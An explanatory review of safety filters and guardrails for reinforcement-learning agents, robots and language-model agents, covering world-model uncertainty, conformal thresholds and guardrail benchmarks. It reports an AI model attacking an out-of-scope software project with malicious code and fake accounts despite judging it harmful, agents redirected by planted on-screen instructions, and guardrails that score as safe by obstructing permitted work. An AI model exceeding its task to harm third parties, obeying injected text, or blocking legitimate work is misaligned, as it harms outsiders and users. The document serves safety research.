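Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested how well an agent avoids familiar dangers in new places. In small grids with one goal square and one lava square, a deep Q-network still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the estimates of nine networks reduced these catastrophes. So did adding a classifier that learned from the agent's accidents in training and blocked actions it classified as catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with this classifier reached the goal less often than the plain network, probably because the classifier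 also blocked safe actions.

The same approach brought no significant improvement in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues combined five agents, trained on between 10 and 200 levels. They suspect the results differ because the fatal action on the grid comes one step before the lava, while in CoinRun the agent jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and cannot change course in mid-air.

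The five agents' value estimates helped to predict catastrophes. After training on only 10 levels, a warning score that included the disagreement between them predicted a fall one step ahead better than their average alone. The advantage shrank for falls ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call a person. But the warning works best one step before the agent lands in lava, when the agent is already in the air and it is too late to act.

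### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

For a warning to come in time, the agent has to anticipate when it will no longer know what happens next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds this ability to the kind of filter that protected the bag of Skittles. An example with a simulated car shows why the original filter needs it. A world model learned to predict the car's movements from images, but its training data never showed the car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the car drove into the rectangle in the model's predictions, it suddenly reappeared somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

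Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measures the disagreement u between its members. The measure leaves out ordinary randomness. If every member predicts that a die will land on each side one time in six, the outcome is uncertain but the members agree, so u is 0. The safety margin then becomes

min( l(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where l(z) is the usual margin for known failures, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling constant. The margin is negative if the latent state shows a known failure or if the ensemble disagrees too much, and the reachability equation then works as before. MOReL's halt state also penalises the unknown during planning, whereas UNISafe learns an escape route that can take over from any policy.

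Seo and colleagues measure the disagreement about a movement because the predicted state alone can be misleading. A model may predict an ordinary position for the car even when its prediction is unreliable. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter built with a detector that checked only whether predicted states looked familiar recognised 56 percent of unsafe states. A filter built with UNISafe's measure recognised 95 percent.

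They also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

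UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the earlier filter, and the robot completed more tasks even with five times as many interventions. The filter in the last row, which treats randomness as a lack of knowledge, prevented slightly more failures, but the robot often ran out of time.

A large study supports the idea that world models make errors where training data are scarce. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and studied its hallucinations, which are predictions that look convincing but don't match what would really happen. They found three kinds. The model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, ignore the agent's action, or make predictions that become inconsistent over several steps, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into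 play after a point.

They also found three warning signs that need no labels. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction shifts while the model is still refining it, and the third is how much it varies when the model starts from different random noise. On about 9,000 sequences that the model hadn't trained on, all three rose with the actual prediction error.

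Hansen and Wang use these warning signs to collect better data. The agent's model predicts the results of several courses of action, and the agent carries out the one with the strongest warning signs and trains the model on the result. As few as 50 real runs adapted the model to a new environment. The method works well in a simulator, but it deliberately sends the agent into situations where its model is least reliable. On a real robot, this kind of exploration carries the risk described by the destruction theorem.

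### When every model is wrong in the same way

Even with plenty of data, a model can make wrong predictions if conditions have changed since the data were collected. Suppose five models have learned from a car's records on dry roads. For a speed of 10 m/s, they predict stopping distances between 9.9 and 10.1 m. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs 20 m. The models are wrong by about 10 m but disagree by only 0.2 m, because they learned from the same data and nothing in their input shows that the road has changed. Low disagreement means that the training data constrain the prediction tightly, which can be true even when the data are out of date.

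*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a further weakness in the type of latent world model used in the Dreamer family of agents, which it studied on four simulated tasks. Imagined runs of 50 steps were started from unfamiliar states. In a model that works with positions and speeds, such a run typically becomes unstable, and the ensemble's growing disagreement reveals the problem. In the latent model, the run tended to drift back towards states that were common in training, where the ensemble agreed again even though the real system would have ended up somewhere else. If the familiar states are also the successful ones, the agent expects too much reward as well. The paper describes its pictures of this drift as observations, not definitive findings, but the car that jumped out of the forbidden rectangle behaved in much the same way.

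In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times faster. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

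Another method, ACoFi, also failed. It adjusts its alarm threshold when the filter's value estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. But the value function had learned from the same faulty world model, so its estimates were consistent even though they were wrong.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

Cao and Bansal's remedy is to check the world model against reality while the robot is working. At each step, the filter does the following:

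1. It encodes the latest camera image as a latent state and measures the distance between this state and the one the world model had predicted.
2. It uses the distances recorded so far to choose a radius, which is larger when recent predictions have been poor.
3. It predicts the next latent state for the proposed action and considers every latent state within that radius of the prediction.
4. It searches this set for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the safety policy takes over.

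When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like the original. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The filter then widened its radius, found dangerous states within it and steered the car away in time.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that keeps adjusting itself as conditions change. The designer chooses the share α of errors that may exceed the radius. At step t, the radius is set so that a share 1 − α_t of the recorded errors lie within it, where α_t starts at α and changes after each observation:

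α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if it wasn't, and λ controls the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal used an α of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05 on their robot arms. Each error outside the radius then lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each error inside it raises α_t by 0.01. Five large errors in a row take α_t from 0.2 to 0, and the radius jumps to its maximum. (A fixed conformal threshold, calculated from earlier runs, sets this maximum. The filter also starts there, because it has no errors to go on yet.)

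This method comes with a guarantee that holds however the conditions change. Without the maximum, the share of errors outside the radius differs from α after T steps by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

which is 17/T with these settings. After 170 steps, or about 11 seconds at 15 steps a second, the share is therefore at most 30 percent. The maximum weakens the guarantee. For the settings on the physical robot, Cao and Bansal's theorem implies only that, with a probability of at least 75 percent, no more than 45 percent of errors plus 17/T fall outside. It also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Nor does it limit the number of accidents, since the errors outside the radius could all come at the worst moment. The experiments are a better reason to use the method.

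In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a similar success rate. Cao and Bansal then made the model less accurate by changing the length of its time steps or feeding it old images. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had the fewest failures. This was partly because UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, which stalled the robot and often kept it from finishing the task. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than it had with the more accurate model, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

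The physical robot had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions, with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs:

| Condition | Result for throws that would have failed |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | All four filters rescued many |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | The new filter and UNISafe rescued many, and the other two very few |
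| Camera images ten steps old | The new filter rescued twice as many as the next best |

The old images explain the difference between the two best filters. UNISafe's ensemble disagreed about sudden jerks because they are unusual actions, but it agreed on wrong predictions from old images, which look normal. Twenty throws per condition are enough to show large differences but not to establish a failure rate. The search for the worst state takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 17 or 18, which still fits within the 67 milliseconds available.

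The two approaches complement each other. UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar situations before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't detect when a familiar situation has changed. Cao and Bansal's filter does, but only after the world model has made a visible error, which is why they describe it as reactive.

For the braking car, that can be too late. While the car holds its speed, it moves exactly as predicted on both wet and dry roads, so the filter can't distinguish them. At 10 m/s, the first error appears when the car brakes 15 m from the wall. After half a second it has travelled 4.7 m instead of the predicted 4.4 m. It now has 10.3 m left and needs 15.3 m to stop, and since it is already braking at full force, extra caution can't help. The car would have had to test its brakes earlier, while it still had room, much as the driver of the rental car does by starting slowly.

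## Foreseeing harm in agents built on language models

An agent that works on a computer can also make harm unavoidable long before anything looks wrong. Such an agent is usually a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) with access to tools. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes its next action, such as a command or a mouse click. It receives the result as text or a screenshot.

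*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to set up a Python project. To get the code running, the agent may change the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The code then works, and a check of that one action would probably find nothing wrong. But the change can break package managers and other important services that depend on the old version, and repairing them can mean reinstalling the system.

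Harm can also build up over several routine steps. In an example from *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link, which exposes confidential data. Robots controlled by language models have the same problem. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical household robot that opens a window to let out smoke. The wind then blows loose papers into a spill and spreads the contamination.

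Unlike the braking car, an agent built on a language model may be able to predict accidents such as broken installations and leaked files before any agent has caused one, because its training text includes many accounts of them. The designer can also describe the failure set in ordinary sentences, such as a rule against publishing personal data.

### Describing the consequences in words

SafePred, the system that Chen and colleagues built, uses a language model as its world model. It is a guardrail, the usual name in this field for a safety filter, and it works as follows:

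1. Before the task starts, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules and merges the duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model receives the proposal, a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It describes what will change on the screen. It also describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by blocking a later step or making a change that nobody can undo.
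4. In the same reply, it lists the rules that the action would break and explains why. The violations determine a risk score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the world model suggests a safer way to continue, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a fixed number of attempts.

SafePred predicts distant harm without simulating the steps in between, so for such harm its world model works much like a direct danger model that also outputs an explanation of its score. Chen and colleagues argue that long chains of predicted screens are unreliable, partly because an attacker can change what the agent sees at any moment.

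In one recorded case, the agent had to indent some lines of code but was about to give up because of a planted on-screen instruction to stop. The world model predicted that the screen would not change and the task would remain undone. It gave a risk score of 0.8 and advised the agent to ignore the instruction, select the lines and press Tab. In another case, the agent was about to type a placeholder password into an administrator prompt. SafePred warned that the password could end up in logs or scripts, so the agent waited for a person to enter the password.

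Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They took the tasks from OS-Harm, which covers planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour in desktop programs, and WASP, which covers planted instructions on websites.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules kept | OS-Harm, tasks completed | WASP, rules kept | WASP, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
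| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current state | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred and HarmonyGuard both used Qwen3-Max, so SafePred's lead doesn't come from a stronger model. Much of that lead is in completed tasks, which suggests that its advice on how to continue was at least as useful as its warnings.

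There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as writing insecure code. Without a guardrail, the agent broke the rules in only three of them. SafePred prevented all three violations, but so did the general safety prompt, under which the agent completed almost no tasks. SafePred's published completion rate for these tasks is 35 percent, the same as for the whole benchmark, but the other published figures imply 11 completed tasks out of 44, or 25 percent, one task more than without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include delayed or cumulative harm.

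SafePred also makes the agent slower and more expensive. On OS-Harm, it tripled the running time and almost doubled the number of tokens, the word fragments that providers usually use to measure a language model's work. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller world model on about 1,500 predictions from larger ones. An agent using this model followed the rules in 94 percent of tasks but completed only 23 percent. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this result doesn't show how well the smaller model would do elsewhere.

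### Replacing the description with a compact state

Lin and colleagues consider verbal lookahead too slow for agents that act in real time, because a language model has to reread a growing history before every action. Their guardrail, DreamGuard, summarises the run in a latent state of fixed size. A small language model converts observations and actions into lists of numbers. A recurrent network uses these to update the latent state at every step and to predict the state that would follow the proposed action.

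DreamGuard calculates two scores from this prediction. The hazard score estimates whether the action itself would do harm, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the run is heading for harm later. To train the prefix-risk score, the algorithm gives a step that comes k steps before the first hazardous action the target

exp(−(k − 1)/ρ),

where ρ sets how quickly the target fades. Beyond a maximum distance, the target is 0. If ρ is 2, for example, the last three steps before the hazard have targets of 0.37, 0.61 and 1. Like a safety critic's score, the target falls with distance from the failure, but it comes directly from a labelled recording, as in the intrinsic-fear method.

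A single early sign of trouble is usually weak, so DreamGuard keeps two running averages of the prefix-risk score, one with a longer memory than the other. It combines them with the hazard score by a rule called noisy-or:

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three values after weighting. Values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give an S of 0.79, so three moderate warnings add up to a strong one. DreamGuard blocks the action if the hazard score is too high and puts it on hold if S is too high. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal prediction, using the highest score from each of a set of safe runs, so that only a chosen share of similar safe runs should raise an alarm.

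They trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over many steps. They then tested it on other runs from SafetyDrift and on three benchmarks that mostly contain immediate hazards, and ran SafePred on the same recordings:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard and SafePred | Safe runs stopped, DreamGuard and SafePred | Time per check, DreamGuard and SafePred |
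|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96% and 37% | 4% and 44% | 0.03 s and 7.7 s |
| AgentDojo | 77% and 34% | 29% and 5% | 0.03 s and 8.0 s |
| Agent Security Bench | 74% and 38% | 14% and 1% | 0.02 s and 7.3 s |
| ASSE-Security | 77% and 15% | 10% and 31% | 0.02 s and 19.4 s |

DreamGuard takes an average of 25 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough for almost any agent. Its F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 96.4 percent on SafetyDrift but between 74.9 and 82.9 percent on the other benchmarks. A threshold that stopped 4 percent of safe runs on SafetyDrift stopped 29 percent on AgentDojo, so a designer would need recordings of safe runs from the agent's own work to set the threshold.

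SafePred's poor results warrant some caution because Lin and colleagues built the competing system, and their test on recordings counts only alarms, not the advice that helped SafePred's agent finish its tasks. In Chen and colleagues' own test on recorded WASP runs, SafePred classified 90.6 percent of actions correctly.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard also stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96 percent of unsafe runs, and its warnings came 3.6 steps ahead on average. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 35 percent, but many hazards there have little build-up. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state on this benchmark instead of the predicted next state, false alarms rose from 10 to 25 percent, and the system caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

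In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73 percent and preserved 90 percent of the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the guardrails compared. More than a quarter of the unsafe cases still got through. DreamGuard also can't suggest a safer action, so an agent it stops has to find an alternative itself.

*JANUS* (2026) uses simulated agent runs to train one model both to identify current risks and to anticipate unsafe outcomes from an unfinished run.

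### Does a prediction make the agent safer?

Better results with a guardrail don't prove that its predictions caused the improvement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined this by giving predictions different amounts of influence over the same agents. They compared three conditions:

- Without prediction, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
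- With advisory prediction, the agent can ask a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- With binding prediction, a guardrail checks proposed actions and refuses those that the world model rates as too risky. The agent has to revise a refused action, and the guardrail checks the new version.

The world model's method came from SafePred. In the main comparison, the same language model was both the agent and the world model. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks. The table gives the results without prediction, with advisory prediction and with binding prediction, in that order. The HarnessAudit scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column is the percentage of household runs that completed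 the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Digital safety score | Digital task completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0, 24.2, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4, 20.0, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3, 28.9, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5, 22.0, 26.0 |

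Binding prediction raised the digital safety score of all four models by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but task completion was clearly lower for GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra. In the household, Gemini completed many more tasks safely, GLM completed fewer, and the other two changed little. Advisory prediction had no consistent effect, and it lowered the digital safety score of two models.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the world model in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower in the advisory condition, a drop that must be due to either chance or the mere presence of the tool. Qwen's digital safety score without prediction ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of experiments. The gains of 8 and 10 points for Qwen and GLM are large enough to take seriously, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not.

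Binding prediction used an average of 850,000 tokens per digital task, about 6.3 times as many as the agent used without prediction, because each refusal leads to a new proposal and another check. On household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many. Changing the world model didn't clearly improve the method. The digital safety score rose by only 2.7 points when Gemini made the predictions for Qwen and 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, and task completion fell slightly in both cases.

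Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, on recordings where they knew what happened next. They tested seven models on predicting whether a particular later action would be risky, up to six actions ahead in digital work and three in household work. For example, suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes it with people's names still in it. When the agent reads the report, the model should predict that the third action, publishing the summary, will break a rule.

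Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the current one. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless. The decline wasn't steady for every model, and it was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments. Part of the decline is unavoidable in this test because the model has to predict what the agent will do as well as what will follow, and an agent that could leak the names might instead remove them.

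### Safety through obstruction

To find out whether agents benefit from what a prediction contains, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the predictions in the binding condition. The most drastic change was to invert them, so that the guardrail received a warning about each action that the world model considered safe and a go-ahead for each action that it considered risky. They also tried replacing the prediction with the real outcome, which they obtained by carrying out the action in a separate copy of the environment. Each cell gives the digital safety score, then task completion:

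| What the guardrail used | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8, 83.6 | 64.4, 85.7 | 69.5, 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1, 82.4 | 74.5, 77.3 | 72.2, 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1, 13.7 | 87.4, 19.8 | 100.0, 4.7 |
| Real outcome of the action | 84.7, 78.3 | 73.8, 78.6 | 82.4, 89.7 |

All three models got their highest safety score from deliberately wrong predictions. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted guardrail refuses most of what the agent needs to do. The safety score counts violations, so an agent that does nothing scores well. The inverted guardrail would allow a dangerous action such as publishing the report, but the agent can't reach that step if it can't open the report.

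A guardrail can therefore raise a safety score by obstructing the agent, even if it foresees no harm. Obstruction probably accounts for part of the gain from normal predictions too, especially for GLM, whose safety score rose by 10.1 points while its task completion fell by 8.4. It explains Qwen's gain poorly, since Qwen's safety score rose by 8.3 points and its completion fell by only 1.2. Comparing a guardrail with one that refuses the same number of actions at random would separate the effect of foresight from that of obstruction.

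In four milder tests, Zhao and colleagues changed only the text and numbers that accompanied the world model's judgement of whether an action was risky. When they replaced the explanation with an unrelated remark about folders, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its task completion fell to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions, but the guardrail still had the original risk judgement to use. In this test, Qwen didn't need the explanation to stay safe, though the explanation helped it complete tasks.

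The tests with real outcomes are more favourable to foresight. With real outcomes, Gemini's safety score was 10.2 points higher than with normal predictions, and it completed slightly more tasks, so better predictions could help this model. Qwen and GLM became no safer. A trial run shows only what one action does, so it can't reveal that the action makes a violation possible three steps later.

### Predicting harm and causing it anyway

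A correct warning helps only if it leads to a better action. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household runs, the agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. The danger was unchanged, and the world model's output included the fact that the strip was still live, but this time its risk estimate was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The action was approved, the agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

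Agents also used predictions as reassurance. One agent had already prepared a compliance report when it consulted the world model about filing it. The model predicted zero risk, so the agent filed the report without checking further, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. In digital tasks where predictions were advisory, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was between 0 and 20 percent.

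Many agents don't look ahead unless forced to. Qian and colleagues let nine language models that can process images try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the four tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. GPT-5 used it in 21 percent of runs, and one small model used it in 7 percent. For questions about images, a video generator supplied the predictions, and GPT-5 never used it.

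Models that looked ahead in more runs did no better. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in 99.6 percent of runs, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. For seven of the nine models, the average success rate was no higher with the simulator than without it, and forcing them to use it made the results worse still. The models often got stuck in loops of replanning or misread the simulator's output, and they tended to test only the action they already favoured. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them, as a planning agent does when it scores many action sequences.

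These experiments measured success rather than safety, and newer models may use a simulator better. One result does concern avoidance, because the game FrozenLake requires the agent to cross a grid without falling. With the simulator, GPT-5's success rate in the game rose from 77 to 89 percent, while the largest Qwen model's fell from 61 to 45 percent.

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and act against it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

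Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

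These models did not apply the prediction when choosing an action. Asking the question separately, in a guardrail that can block the action, might have stopped some of the attacks, but the answers would also need checking. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, every model they analysed sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too.

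## Testing whether the warnings can be relied on

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, so when dangerous actions are rare, it depends almost entirely on the harmless ones. If 1 in every 100 actions that an agent proposes is dangerous, a predictor that never warns is 99 percent accurate but misses every dangerous action.

More useful measures treat dangerous and safe actions separately. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that trigger a warning, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that trigger a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose a predictor with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent checks 10,000 actions:

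| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

This predictor is 95 percent accurate, which is less accurate than never warning at all. Its precision is 15 percent, because only 90 of its 585 warnings are correct. For half of its warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent.

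Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous. If only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same predictor has a precision of less than 2 percent. On a test set in which half of the actions are dangerous, its precision is 95 percent. A designer who reads the 95 percent figure in a paper should therefore recalculate it using the base rate in the agent's real work. Whether the false alarms matter depends on what a warning triggers. Slowing down unnecessarily 495 times may be acceptable, but a person who gets 585 calls, 495 of them false alarms, will probably stop taking them seriously.

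In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy can be misleading. They asked three open models to classify 34,912 recorded moments of robot navigation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only 4 percent were unsafe. Given the last 32 camera frames, Qwen2.5-VL was right 73 percent of the time but didn't recognise a single unsafe moment. Answering "safe" every time would have scored 72 percent. None of the 96 combinations of model, input and length of history recognised more than 1.06 percent of the unsafe moments, or about 15 of 1,419. The models were fairly small and had no training for this task, so larger or specially trained ones may do much better.

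Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as the warning, because recognising a moment that is already unsafe is too late, and measured how far ahead the warning came. A warning is actionable if it leaves enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin. Anything later is too late, and anything more than a few seconds earlier is too early. The upper limit is needed because an alarm that is almost always on will precede every accident. Suppose a car needs half a second to react, 2 s to stop and half a second of margin. A warning 3 s ahead is actionable, and one 2 s ahead is too late. Qwen classified situations best overall, but a less accurate model gave better early warnings in several configurations.

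A warning can be correct for the wrong reason, so when Zhao and colleagues tested language-model agents, they also checked whether the predictor had named at least one of the rules the agent broke. Naming the right rule matters when the agent uses the explanation to choose a safer action.

### Setting the threshold from recorded hazards

Most danger predictors output a score, and a threshold turns the score into a warning. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the miss rate stays below a given limit.

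Mootz and colleagues used it in their maze study. They had 598 hazards, meaning actions known to end in a collision, that had played no part in training the predictor. They wanted to miss at most 2 percent of new hazards. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Calculate the danger score of each of the 598 hazards.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the permitted miss rate by one more than the number of hazards. This gives 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which rounds down to 11.
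4. Use the 11th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at least that much.

If a new hazard is of the same kind as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8 percent.

This argument doesn't require a good predictor, because calibration limits the miss rate however good the predictor is. Random scores would give the same miss rate, but the filter would then refuse about 98 percent of safe actions. A better predictor would produce fewer of these false alarms.

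It does require enough hazards. With n recorded hazards and a permitted miss rate of δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. There is no such score unless k is at least 1, which means that

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

Even if the designer sets the threshold at the lowest score among n recorded hazards, a new hazard has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring lower and being missed. Limiting misses to 5 percent therefore takes 19 recorded hazards, 2 percent takes 49, and 1 in 1,000 takes 999. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a warning system for a small drone on 25 unsafe flights, so the strictest limit it can enforce is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent.

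A designer with too few hazards to learn from can still meet a strict limit on missed hazards by warning almost all the time. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a warning rule using only the ranking of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)δ, where n is the number of hazards in the data and δ is the limit on the miss rate. With 99 hazards and a limit of 1 in 1,000, such a rule has to warn in at least 90 percent of safe situations.

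The method needs little data when the limits are looser. Luo and colleagues built a driver-warning system on a model that predicts where nearby cars will go. Most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples, and many had false-alarm rates below 1 percent. But collecting 999 hazards could mean 999 crashes, which is practical in a simulator but unacceptable on a road.

### What breaks the guarantee

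The guarantee fails mainly when new hazards differ from the recorded ones. A threshold set on dry roads may be far too high for wet ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples.

The agent can also cause the change itself by updating its policy. It then gets into different situations, and the old threshold no longer has a guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this by adding a safety margin that grows with the size of the update. It assumes a known limit on how strongly the surroundings react to a policy change. Without such a limit, the designer needs new hazards and a new threshold.

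A filter calibrated on random actions also has no guarantee once a planner proposes the actions, because a search for high reward tends to find the hazards that the filter scores too low. (Adaptive thresholds respond to changing conditions, but they limit only the long-run share of errors.)

Even if nothing changes, the limit holds only on average, including over possible sets of recorded hazards, and a small set can be unrepresentative by chance. With 49 independent hazards and a limit of 2 percent, there is an 8 percent chance that the true miss rate is above 5 percent. With 598 hazards, the true miss rate will rarely be above 3 percent.

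The limit on misses is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so a filter can meet it while missing most hazards of a rare kind. Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many warnings fail at once. They found little sign of clustering in two sets of driving data.

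The limit applies to each hazard, not to a whole day's work. An agent that proposes 50 independent hazards, each with a 2 percent chance of getting through, has a 64 percent chance of carrying out at least one. A refusal helps only if the backup policy works. In the maze study the backup is to brake, and Mootz and colleagues found no later collisions in the 2,500 braking manoeuvres they checked.

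### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

Two filters with the same miss rate can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Mootz and colleagues traced part of this difference to what the filter's latent state contains.

In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. A block is placed randomly in each episode. The system receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and speed, so only the images show the block. Each action is five pushes. If the filter rejects an action, the backup policy brakes the ball. The researchers counted an action as a hazard if it led to contact with a wall or the block, either at once or before the ball could brake to a stop. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17 percent of the actions were hazards.

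The researchers compared three places where safety labels can enter:

- In the first design, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns from the labels to judge actions by the planner's latent state.
- In the second, the labels are part of the world model's own training, so the planner's latent state should also keep what matters for safety.
- In the third, the world model stays as it was, and a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone. The planner uses one latent state and the filter uses the other.

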